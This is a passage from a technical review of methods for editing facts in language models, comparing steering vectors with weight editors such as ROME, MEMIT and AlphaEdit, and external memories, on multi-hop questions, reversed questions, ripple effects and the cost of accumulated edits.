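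If the model worked out the continent from the country it had just been given for Tokyo, the continent should rarely change when the country didn't. The results are therefore evidence against step-by-step propagation, but they don't rule it out, because each level had its own prompt. The country the model represents while answering about the continent may differ from the one it gives when asked directly. Sakata and colleagues don't determine the mechanism.

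### Questions that need a second fact

A model may have learned that Tokyo is in Asia as a separate fact, so it may not need two steps to answer a question about Tokyo's continent. Other questions do seem to require two steps. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models identified John Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono only in later ones. If the second step starts too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about the spouse.

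In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used the same kind of question to study facts added by fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. For example, Shi would teach a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan, then ask for the head of state of that person's country. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts and correctly answered 86 to 91% of questions about the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. But they correctly answered only 30% of the questions that combined the two, compared with 51 to 54% for their original facts.

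Shi traced the failure to the words that stand for the country, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In the middle layers, the hidden state at the end of this phrase was no closer to the model's usual state for "Japan" than before training. Shi then replaced this hidden state with the one that the original model produces for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

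The replacement is the same as adding a difference vector, the state for "Japan" minus the state already there. This supports the idea that adding a vector can change a dependent fact too, provided it changes the intermediate answer before later layers use it. In tests on unedited models, inserting the right state in late layers didn't help.

This could also explain part of the pattern in RippleEdits scores. A late edit that only makes "Germany" more likely can help with Compositionality II, where the answer is Germany, but not with Compositionality I, where the answer is Berlin. In tests by Cao and colleagues, MEGA scored 28% on Compositionality I and 45% on Compositionality II with GPT-2 XL, and it also did better on Compositionality II with Llama 2. But SAKE did better on Compositionality I with GPT-2 XL, scoring 60% compared with 35% on Compositionality II, so this explanation must be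 incomplete.

Some models skip the intermediate step because they have learned a direct link between the subject and the final answer. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes about 20% of failures after edits to these shortcuts, which are strongest where the names of the subject and the answer often appear together in the training data. But an edit can still change the answer when the model may have a shortcut. *CaKE* (2025) selected questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even without the words for the intermediate step, then edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, a method that changes weights. About 65% of the answers changed to match the edit.

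Subtracting the old answer's vector can make multi-step questions harder. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes a system that combines written notes in the prompt with steering and a small change to the weights. Notes alone gave 69.0% accuracy on multi-step questions, while steering towards the new answer and away from the old one gave 62.2%. *TASK Memory* attributes the drop to the subtracted vector suppressing notes needed to answer the question. The system therefore only adds the new answer's vector for these questions.

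### Reversed questions

If an edit places Tokyo in France, a list of French cities should include Tokyo. But the edits of Chanin and Sakata change the hidden state only where the prompt names the subject. The question "Which cities are in France?" doesn't mention Tokyo, so the model runs exactly as before. The same is true of a question about a district of Tokyo that names only the district. SAKE could apply its edit to such prompts if its scope detector accepted them, but an edit fitted to produce "France" would still push the model towards the wrong word.

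The steering experiments described so far leave reversed questions out, and the evidence comes from other ways of editing. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. In its tests on invented facts, the right answer to the reversed question was no more likely than a random one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, looked for the same failure after edits. One example makes Paris the capital of England and then asks for the capital of England. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B:

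| Method | Edited direction | Reversed, open question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 1% | 30% |
| GRACE | 98% | 4% | 40% |
| IKE | 98% | 52% | 77% |

GRACE is the closest of these to a vector edit, because it replaces hidden states with stored ones. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can read it in either direction. The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret because "yes" was always the right answer after the edit, so a general shift towards "yes" would raise them.

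Most of the methods didn't make the right answer to the reversed question any more probable. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains this by saying that an edit fitted to one internal state, or key, may not take effect when the reversed question produces a different key. The paper discusses models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Recent analyses find reversal failures even in these models.

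Unedited models have a milder form of the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests of 13 models, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models apparently stored the link in both directions but had trouble recalling it in one. But in an edited model, the edit may never have created the reverse link.

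### Why edits spread unevenly

Edits also change many facts that they should leave alone. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five weight editors on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

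Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, offer a way to predict which facts will change. A fact's gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the probability of its answer. They compare the gradients of two facts before the edit:

similarity = cos(gradient of the edited fact, gradient of the related fact)

If the two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, the similarity is close to 1, and an edit to one should change the other. In tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, the correlation between this similarity and the spread of the edit was up to 0.85.

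Facts can share weights without being logically connected, which explains some of the mistakes edited models make. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's stated citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the two sentences were very similar. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. An added vector could cause the same mistakes if later layers use the same direction for several questions.

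Huang and colleagues found that the closer a fact's key was to the edit's key, the more often the edit changed a fact that should have stayed the same. Facts that should have changed did so correctly most often when their keys were moderately close, perhaps because an edit can't easily give very similar keys different new answers. Both studies report only correlations. Popularity correlates much less strongly with successful changes, at 0.13 to 0.22 in the tests by Sakata and colleagues.

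Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, argue that the spread depends on how the model represents relations in the first place. They trained small models from scratch on the family relations of 1,000 invented families. All the models memorised their training facts, but only some could infer the reversed facts that the researchers had left out. In those models, a bilinear formula described the relations well:

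score(s, o) = sᵀMo

In the score sᵀMo, s and o are the model's hidden states for two people, and M is a matrix for the relation. The score should be close to 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it's false. Since sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, transposing the matrix for "husband" gives one for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father". In the middle layers of a model that could reverse facts, the score identified the right person more than 95% of the time. Fixed offsets and the affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues did little better than random guessing among three candidates.

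Kim and colleagues then changed who the models named as someone's husband by retraining part of one layer. The edit almost always worked, whether or not the model had this structure, but only models with the structure also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. Across the models, the fit of the bilinear formula accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to such related facts. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, which come before the layers where the structure was clearest (6 to 9). Edits to a subject's hidden state also have to be made early. The models had about 200 million weights and were trained only on tidy family records. Kim and colleagues did not check whether large pretrained models represent any facts this way.

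## How does an added vector relate to an edit of the weights?

ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights, but both begin by steering. They search for a vector that, when added to the activations at the subject's last token, makes the model give the new object. They then change the weights so that the model produces this vector itself. Mathematically, a ROME edit is equivalent to adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

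### Training an editor to produce the vector

When Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, each sentence needed its own search. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, trained a single editor instead. (Hernandez also led the work on linear maps of relations.) Their method, REMEDI, turns a written description of a fact into a vector. To place Paris in Germany, it runs the model on "Paris is in the country of Germany" and averages the hidden states of all the tokens after "Paris". If this average is a, and h is the hidden state at the last token of "Paris" in the prompt to be edited, then

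h becomes h + Ma + b

The matrix M and the vector b are the same for every fact. REMEDI applies its affine map to the description and adds the result to the state being edited. SAKE also uses an affine map, but applies it to the state itself.

To edit facts, Hernandez and colleagues trained M and b on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The training rewards a high probability for the new object and a low one for the old object. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions for the words between the subject and the answer. Without that penalty, the editor could learn to make the model write "Germany" immediately after "Paris".

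Chanin and colleagues' swap subtracts a direction for the old object, which the editor doesn't receive as an input. But the averaged tokens come after "Paris", so attention can carry information about Paris to them, perhaps including its real country. The vector can therefore vary with the subject even though the formula doesn't use h to compute it.

These are the results on 5,000 other CounterFact edits:

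| Method | New object more probable than old | Neighbouring subjects | Similarity to original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80% | 100% | 40.5 |
| Subject's name replaced by another | 80% | 100% | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98% | 100% | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27.0 |

REMEDI did about as well in GPT-2 XL (97%) and Llama 2 13B (98%), where stating the fact in the prompt worked 84% of the time. For each new fact, it needs only one extra run of the model to encode the description, with no search.

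We can infer little about the vector from REMEDI's perfect score on neighbouring subjects, because REMEDI adds the vector only at the subject the user names. Hernandez and colleagues also conclude from ROME's 79% score that ROME changes related facts about 21% of the time. This estimate is probably far too high, because GPT-J scored only 83% on neighbouring subjects before any edit in the original tests of ROME.

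The last column compares how the model continues "Paris is" before and after the edit. By this measure, REMEDI damages the rest of the model's description of a subject more than a prompt does. For example, GPT-J described a composer born in Venice after an edit changed Leonhard Euler's field of work to opera, and it described an anime series after an edit gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin.

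Some of these side effects are reasonable consequences of the new fact. In another test, Hernandez and colleagues gave everyday things new features, such as making an olive metal. The probability of related features, such as being shiny, rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when they put the new feature in the prompt instead.

The vectors can also reinforce what a prompt already contains. Given a sentence from someone's biography, GPT-J chose the right occupation out of 28 55% of the time. Adding a vector computed from the same sentence raised this to 71%. When the prompt left out the biography, the vector raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. But Llama 2 13B reached 71% from the biography alone, and the vector added only one percentage point. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 handled most of their examples without any editing.

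### ROME's search for a vector

An MLP first turns the hidden state into a longer vector k, then multiplies k by a matrix W. The layer adds the result, Wk, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Wk is a value that contains facts about it. ROME changes only this matrix, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

To edit a fact about Paris, ROME runs the model on "Paris" after several short random texts and averages the keys at the last token of "Paris" to get k_Paris. With the weights still frozen, it then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Germany" when v replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Paris is a", so that the model still treats Paris as a city.

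Because the layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, replacing Wk_Paris with v has the same effect as adding

δ = v − Wk_Paris

So δ is a difference vector, the new MLP output minus the old one. If ROME only added δ whenever someone asked about Paris, it would be an ordinary steering method.

### From the vector to the weights

The next step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that gives v for the key k_Paris and changes the output for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues measure that change as a squared error over the keys already stored in the layer. The solution is

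Ŵ = W + δ(C⁻¹k_Paris)ᵀ / (k_Paris · C⁻¹k_Paris)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, which is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean. The added part is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one.

Multiplying Ŵ by any key k shows what the edit does to other inputs:

Ŵk = Wk + δ × (k_Paris · C⁻¹k) / (k_Paris · C⁻¹k_Paris)

The first term is the MLP's old output. The second is δ multiplied by a number that plays the role of the steering coefficient α. This number is 1 for k_Paris, and for any other key it depends on how much that key overlaps with k_Paris. The edited layer makes this calculation at every token, whether or not the text mentions Paris. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to this matrix as "a conditionally activated steering vector".

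Suppose that C is the identity matrix and k_Paris has length 1, so the coefficient is just the dot product k_Paris · k. If the key for Lyon has an overlap of 0.3 with the one for Paris, Lyon receives 0.3δ. Suppose also that the full δ gains Germany 12 points on France, that smaller amounts have proportional effects, and that France starts 4 points ahead for every French city:

| Subject | Overlap with k_Paris | Germany's gain | Lead after the edit |
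|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 12 | Germany by 8 |
| A city with a similar key | 0.4 | 4.8 | Germany by 0.8 |
| Lyon | 0.3 | 3.6 | France by 0.4 |
| A city with an unrelated key | 0 | 0 | France by 4 |

Real keys have much in common, and this is where C matters. Suppose that keys have two entries, that the first is always 10, and that the second is equally often 1 and −1. Let Paris have the key (10, 1) and Lyon (10, −1). With the identity matrix, Lyon's coefficient would be

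(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10 × 10 + 1 × 1) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

and the edit would move Lyon to Germany along with Paris. But the average of kkᵀ over these keys is

C = | 100  0 |
  | 0    1 |

so C⁻¹k_Paris is (0.1, 1). Lyon's coefficient is then

(0.1 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1) = 0/2 = 0

Multiplying by C⁻¹ discounts whatever most keys share and leaves what sets Paris apart.

### Selective by subject, but not by question

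ROME therefore doesn't need a scope detector. Its coefficient falls gradually as keys become less similar, rather than switching off at a threshold, so subjects with similar keys always receive some of δ. Meng and colleagues expected this, and chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects because they should lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space. The leakage from a single edit was small. ROME lowered the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model gave the true object a higher probability than the new one from 78% to 75% in GPT-2 XL, and from 83% to 79% in GPT-J.

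The key does not protect other facts about the same subject in this way. Attention only carries information forwards, so the key at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask about a river or a mayor, and the model adds the full δ each time. Only the search for δ can limit the damage, and its penalty covers a single prompt, "Paris is a". In one example, after ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. A detector that reads the end of the prompt can in principle distinguish questions about the country from questions about the river, although SAKE's detector often failed to.

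Editing at an earlier layer also has an advantage over SAKE's edit to the last hidden state, because later layers can build on δ. For example, after ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond".

### How permanent is the change?

Unlike a steering vector, a weight edit stays in the model, applies to everyone who uses that copy, and needs no special software to run. Anyone who has saved δ and C⁻¹k_Paris can still undo the edit, apart from rounding, by subtracting the same rank-one matrix from the weights.

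Any lasting change to the model is unsuitable for some purposes. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) considers systems that look up documents and put them in the prompt, which may contradict what the model learned in training. Editing the weights would require knowing the right answer before the question arrives, and the change would remain even though the conflict concerned only one question.

### MEMIT spreads the vector over several layers

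ROME edits one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to store thousands of facts at once. MEMIT first steers the model by adding a vector δ to the hidden state at the subject's last token, adjusting δ by gradient descent until the model gives the new object. In GPT-J, it adds δ at layer 8, the last of the six layers that MEMIT edits.

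According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), the usual settings for GPT-J let the vector δ grow to 75% of the length of the hidden state. In the example of Chanin and colleagues' method, the shift at a single layer was about 10% of the hidden state's length.

MEMIT then changes the MLP weights in layers 3 to 8 so that each layer contributes roughly a sixth of δ. It starts at layer 3 and works upwards. After each change, it measures how much of δ is still missing and divides that among the remaining layers.

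*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out the main mathematical difference from ROME. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the error, trading it off against changes to old keys. For a single edit, MEMIT's formula simplifies to something very close to ROME's. If r is the share of δ assigned to a layer, a key k receives

r × (k_Paris · C₀⁻¹k) / (1 + k_Paris · C₀⁻¹k_Paris)

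where C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a constant, 15,000 for GPT-J, that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old keys. Because of the extra 1 in the denominator, even Paris receives less than r. If k_Paris · C₀⁻¹k_Paris is 1, it receives half. This is a realistic value, since the average of k · C₀⁻¹k over ordinary text is the number of entries in a key divided by the constant, or 16,384/15,000 in GPT-J.

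The later layers make up much of the shortfall. If each of the six layers delivers half of what MEMIT assigns to it, and nothing else changes along the way, the fraction of δ still missing at the end is

(11/12)(9/10)(7/8)(5/6)(3/4)(1/2) ≈ 0.23

so about 77% of the vector arrives. A smaller constant would deliver more of δ to Paris, but at greater cost to the keys already stored.

### Better keys and better vectors

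Better ways of finding steering vectors could in principle improve weight edits too, since the edited weights only reproduce a vector that the editor has already chosen. SUIT, Park and colleagues' method, applies this idea by using two answer directions for δ, and it also refines the key.

They collect keys for 10,000 subjects and find the few directions that account for most of the keys' total squared length. They regard these directions as features that nearly all subjects share, such as being a proper noun, and remove them from the edited subject's key. In the example with two entries, this would remove the first entry, which is 10 for every city, and keep the second.

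ROME's matrix C already discounts shared features, but Meng and colleagues computed it from every token in ordinary text. A feature that most names share and most other words lack may be fairly rare in such text, so C probably discounts it too little. This may be why a separate correction for subjects helps. Park and colleagues report that after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, such a correction gave much higher specificity than AlphaEdit, with no loss of success on the edits themselves.

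In a passage titled "Weight Editing as Residual Steering", Ma and colleagues write a change ΔW to an MLP's matrix as an added vector, δ = ΔWk, where k is the matrix's input. This equation is exact. They then estimate the effect on the new word's score by summing w · δ over the edited layers, where w is the word's output vector, and conclude that the best δ points along w.

That second step holds only if later layers pass δ on unchanged, and for ROME it is a poor approximation. ROME adds δ at the subject, often several tokens before the answer, so attention has to carry its effect to the last position. When Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues inserted the new word's output vector at the subject in GPT-J, it didn't have the same effect as their edits.

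The approximation suits their own method better, because CoRect intervenes where the model is about to produce a word. CoRect picks a word that the documents in the prompt support and finds the MLPs whose output u lowers its score. It then adds

−α × (u · w) / ‖w‖² × w

to each of those outputs. With α at 1, this cancels the part of the output that opposes the word. Ma and colleagues developed it after examining 500 questions on which a model's memory conflicted with the prompt. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer.

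### Turning an existing steering vector into weights

A vector is easiest to convert into a weight edit when it is constant and added at every token. In GPT-2, each MLP ends by adding a fixed bias vector to its output, so adding the steering vector to that bias has exactly the same effect. The model then needs no extra code, but the change still applies to every token of every prompt.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, look for a more selective conversion. They start with a mean difference v between outputs that show some behaviour and outputs that don't. They then make a rank-one change to the output weights W of individual attention heads and MLP neurons:

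ΔW = λuqᵀ

For an input x to such a component, this adds λ(q · x)u to the output. The vector u is v divided by its length, so the edit changes the output only along the steering direction. The vector q determines which inputs trigger the edit, as C⁻¹k_Paris does in ROME. Sun and colleagues set q to Wᵀv, also scaled to length 1, because inputs in that direction already produce the strongest output along v.

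The number λ depends on the cosine g between v and the component's average output. Components that usually push towards the behaviour get a positive λ, those that usually push against it get a negative one, and those with a cosine near zero get no edit. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, a head with a cosine of 0.1 is unchanged. These quantities all have closed formulas, so the conversion requires no gradient descent.

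Sun and colleagues compared methods at settings where each did equally well on ordinary tasks. Steer2Edit improved on the best steering baseline by 17.2% for safety, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for shortening a model's reasoning. They attribute the gain to changing only the components that matter for a behaviour, whereas steering adds its vector for all of them.

They didn't test relational facts, and the algebra suggests that the conversion would not suit a single edit. With q set to Wᵀv, the amount a component writes along v changes from s to

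s × (1 + λ / ‖Wᵀu‖)

The factor in brackets is the same for every input. Suppose v is the difference "located in Germany" minus "located in France", and a head writes −2 along it for Paris and +2 for Berlin. A factor of 2 strengthens the link between each city and its own country. A factor of −1 moves Paris to Germany but also moves Berlin to France. Changing Paris alone requires a q that comes from the subject, as in ROME. Steer2Edit is better suited to strengthening or weakening a behaviour across all inputs.

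### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their experiment with corrupted subjects, to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit. It pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and it worked best in about the same place. This seemed to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts.

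Both results were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many facts, tracing found the strongest effect in layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a fact's location determined where to edit it, ROME should have worked best on each fact at the layers where tracing found the strongest effect.

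Tracing results were almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, MEMIT and fine-tuning. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer for a subject corrupted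 with noise, a task that closely imitates the tracing experiment. Across these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They explain this by suggesting that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The result is less surprising if the edit is seen as steering. The residual stream is a sum, so it doesn't matter which layer contributed "France" as long as δ is large enough to outweigh it and is added early enough for later layers to use. Whether it is early enough depends on the layer and hardly at all on the fact. An edit at the subject in the last layer is too late, because no later attention layer can carry it to the end of the prompt.

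ROME still works in other late layers, but the linear-map edits of Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues stopped working at much earlier layers. One likely reason is that ROME optimises δ for the layer it edits. Gradient descent can find an unusual vector that uses the little attention that remains, whereas a difference between the states of two real cities has to act through the route the model normally uses.

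Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, which remains the best place on average to apply ROME. The type of component seems to matter too. When Meng and colleagues edited attention weights in a late layer of GPT-2 XL instead of an MLP, the model learned to complete the edit prompt with "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. But when the prompt asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the output still described it as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the output described it as the symbol of Rome.

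Newer attribution methods follow individual features through the network. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) starts from a MEMIT edit and uses it to find the features connected with a fact. It replaces the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with an approximation that breaks each output into thousands of features, graphs how those features lead to the answer, and compares the graphs from before and after the edit.

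A single edit changed the graph almost everywhere. Over 500 CounterFact edits, 94% of the features in the new graph counted as newly active. When Friedman and Song counted only changes larger than nearly all of those seen on prompts about neighbouring subjects, the figure fell to 14%. For an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the features that vanished were concentrated at the last token in layers 15 to 25. The recall process would be expected to read out the old answer there, well after the subject's token.

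To check that the features mattered, they activated the newly active ones in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% raised the new object's score by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the whole graph. Single features rarely had much effect. Features chosen by comparing the graphs were no better at suppressing the old answer than features chosen by influence.

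The approximation also became much less faithful on the edited prompts but barely changed on neighbouring ones, so the graphs are least reliable for the edited fact. They can show which parts of the model an edit affects, but Friedman and Song did not use them to predict the best layer to edit. Cao and colleagues used attribution to choose layers, with no clear benefit on GPT-2 XL.

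## What does each way of editing facts cost as edits accumulate?

ROME and MEMIT write their vectors into the weights, so an edited model takes no more time or memory to run than the original. But each edit changes weights that other facts depend on, and these changes accumulate. Steering doesn't change the weights, but the system must store every vector and check on each prompt whether one applies. External memories and statements in the prompt also keep new facts outside the weights.

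### Memories and prompts

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text, such as "Which country is Paris in? Germany". A classifier estimates whether a new question concerns a stored edit. If so, a second, smaller language model answers with that edit in its input. Otherwise the original model answers. The classifier and the second model need training on example edits, but they can then work with several original models without access to those models' weights.

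SERAC adds little processing time. In one test, the original model took 87 milliseconds to process a question. With SERAC, unrelated questions took 92 milliseconds, and questions about edited facts took 31 because a smaller second model answered them. However, a smaller model probably stores fewer facts. It can repeat the edited fact that Paris is in Germany, but it may be unable to name Germany's capital.

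*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, which stores hidden states instead of text. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the input to a chosen layer at the last token of the edited prompt, and the value is a vector found by gradient descent. If a new prompt's input to that layer falls within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output. This has the same effect as adding a difference vector, the value minus the normal output.

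Nearby edits with the same answer can share an entry. In a small question-answering model, 1,000 edits needed 137 entries. When nearly every edit had a different sentence as its answer, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries.

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, sometimes with worked examples. For large collections of facts, retrieval adds only the facts closest to each question. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, stored question-answer pairs and put the two closest in the prompt. Their pairs average about 14 tokens, so including 10,000 of them in every prompt would add about 136,000 tokens, while retrieving two adds fewer than 30.

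The table compares these methods with the others. The times for weight editing and fine-tuning come from tests on Llama 3 8B in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

| | Added vectors | Weight editing | Fine-tuning | External memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation per edit | From two prompts to about 100 paraphrases | About 10 seconds | Under a second, in bulk | SERAC: save the text; GRACE: 100 gradient steps | Write the fact down |
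| Extra storage per edit | From one vector to a full matrix | None | None | SERAC: about 3 kilobytes; GRACE: up to two vectors | A sentence, plus an embedding for retrieval |
| Cost at run time | A scope check and an addition or matrix multiplication | None | None | SERAC: small in most tests; GRACE: 1.32 times the original time | A longer prompt; up to double the time with retrieval |
| Access needed | Hidden states | Weights | Weights | SERAC: inputs and outputs; GRACE: hidden states and gradients | Inputs only |
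| Undoing an edit | Delete the vector | Subtract the saved change or restore a copy | Restore a copy | Delete the entry, if no other edit shares it | Delete the sentence |
| Many edits | Little tested | Older methods collapse within 1,000 | 100,000 in the largest successful test | SERAC: tested to 75; GRACE: to about 5,000 | About 500,000 with retrieval |

A weight edit is harder to undo after later edits, because each of those was fitted to weights that included it. Editing the fact back to its old value can't replace restoring a saved copy of the model. According to Scialanga and colleagues, earlier studies found that such reverse edits fail to restore the original model and can severely harm its overall performance.

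### Storing 10,000 facts

In Llama 2 7B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries. One vector per fact therefore requires

10,000 × 4,096 = 40,960,000 numbers

or about 82 megabytes at two bytes each. A full affine map also needs a matrix for each fact:

10,000 × (4,096² + 4,096) = 167,813,120,000 numbers

This is about 336 gigabytes, or 24 times the size of the model. A scope detector with one centre per fact would double the first figure and barely change the second.

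SAKE's maps should compress well. If an edit uses 100 source states and 100 target states, they vary in at most 198 directions, and the regularised matrix leaves every other direction unchanged. Storing only those 198 directions and their scaling factors reduces the total to about 16 gigabytes. Chanin and colleagues' concept directions need even less storage, because all the cities in a country share one direction. Directions for 200 countries take up 1.6 megabytes, regardless of the number of cities edited. The list of which cities to move where takes additional space.

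Checking 10,000 detectors takes little time, because comparing a state with their centres requires about 41 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion for each token. In tests by Hartvigsen and colleagues, GRACE's run time stayed level as its memory grew to about 4,500 entries.

### The damage from repeated weight edits

Thede and colleagues tested editors on 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. When they edited Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edited copies of some weights and chooses between them at run time, stayed accurate for longer, but by 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model.

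Even small side effects can accumulate. Suppose that each edit adds 5% of its vector δ to the MLP output for Lyon. If 1,000 such vectors have equal lengths and random directions, the total shift is about

0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6

times the length of one full δ. Lyon would then have moved further than the subject of any single edit, though not towards any particular answer. Each new edit also starts from weights that earlier ones have damaged.

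AlphaEdit tries to eliminate these side effects. It collects keys for knowledge that the model should keep and finds the directions in which those keys have no component, called their null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of a key that lies in this space. For a single edit, the formula gives

Ŵk = Wk + δ × (k_Paris · Pk) / (λ + k_Paris · Pk_Paris)

where λ is a small constant that limits the size of the change. If k is one of the protected keys, Pk is zero and the edit has no effect on it. Later edits include a further term to protect the earlier ones.

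In practice, the protected keys have small components in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit has to treat very small values as zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B disturbed the outputs for protected keys. The disturbance grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists several successors to AlphaEdit, including EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate.

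Park and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT and their own method, SUIT, on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. They made the edits either one at a time or in batches of 100:

| Method | Accuracy, one at a time | Specificity, one at a time | Accuracy, batches of 100 | Specificity, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 16.5% | 97.3% | 31.0% |
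| SUIT | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.7% | 74.2% |

AlphaEdit prevented the collapse, but even when edits were made in batches, the model lost more than two thirds of the neighbouring facts it had known. With SUIT, it lost about a quarter. SUIT's more precise keys and vectors therefore matter more when there are many edits. SUIT also preserved general ability much better than AlphaEdit across 5,000 edits.

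### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the method's original accuracy scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. These are the shares of edits after which the new object was more probable than the old one:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22% | 99.5% | 49% | 48% |
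| GPT-J | 16% | 99.8% | 48% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 97% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 99% | 49% | 69% |

As with the 1,000 ROME edits to Llama 2, a score near 50% suggests that the model has collapsed. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, since each edit builds on weights that earlier edits changed. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the test, so the drop at 5,000 edits is also uncertain.

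Llama 3 8B also got worse on other tests. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, its score fell sharply on a test of which requests a model should refuse. Even so, the decline was more gradual than the collapse reported for ROME and MEMIT.

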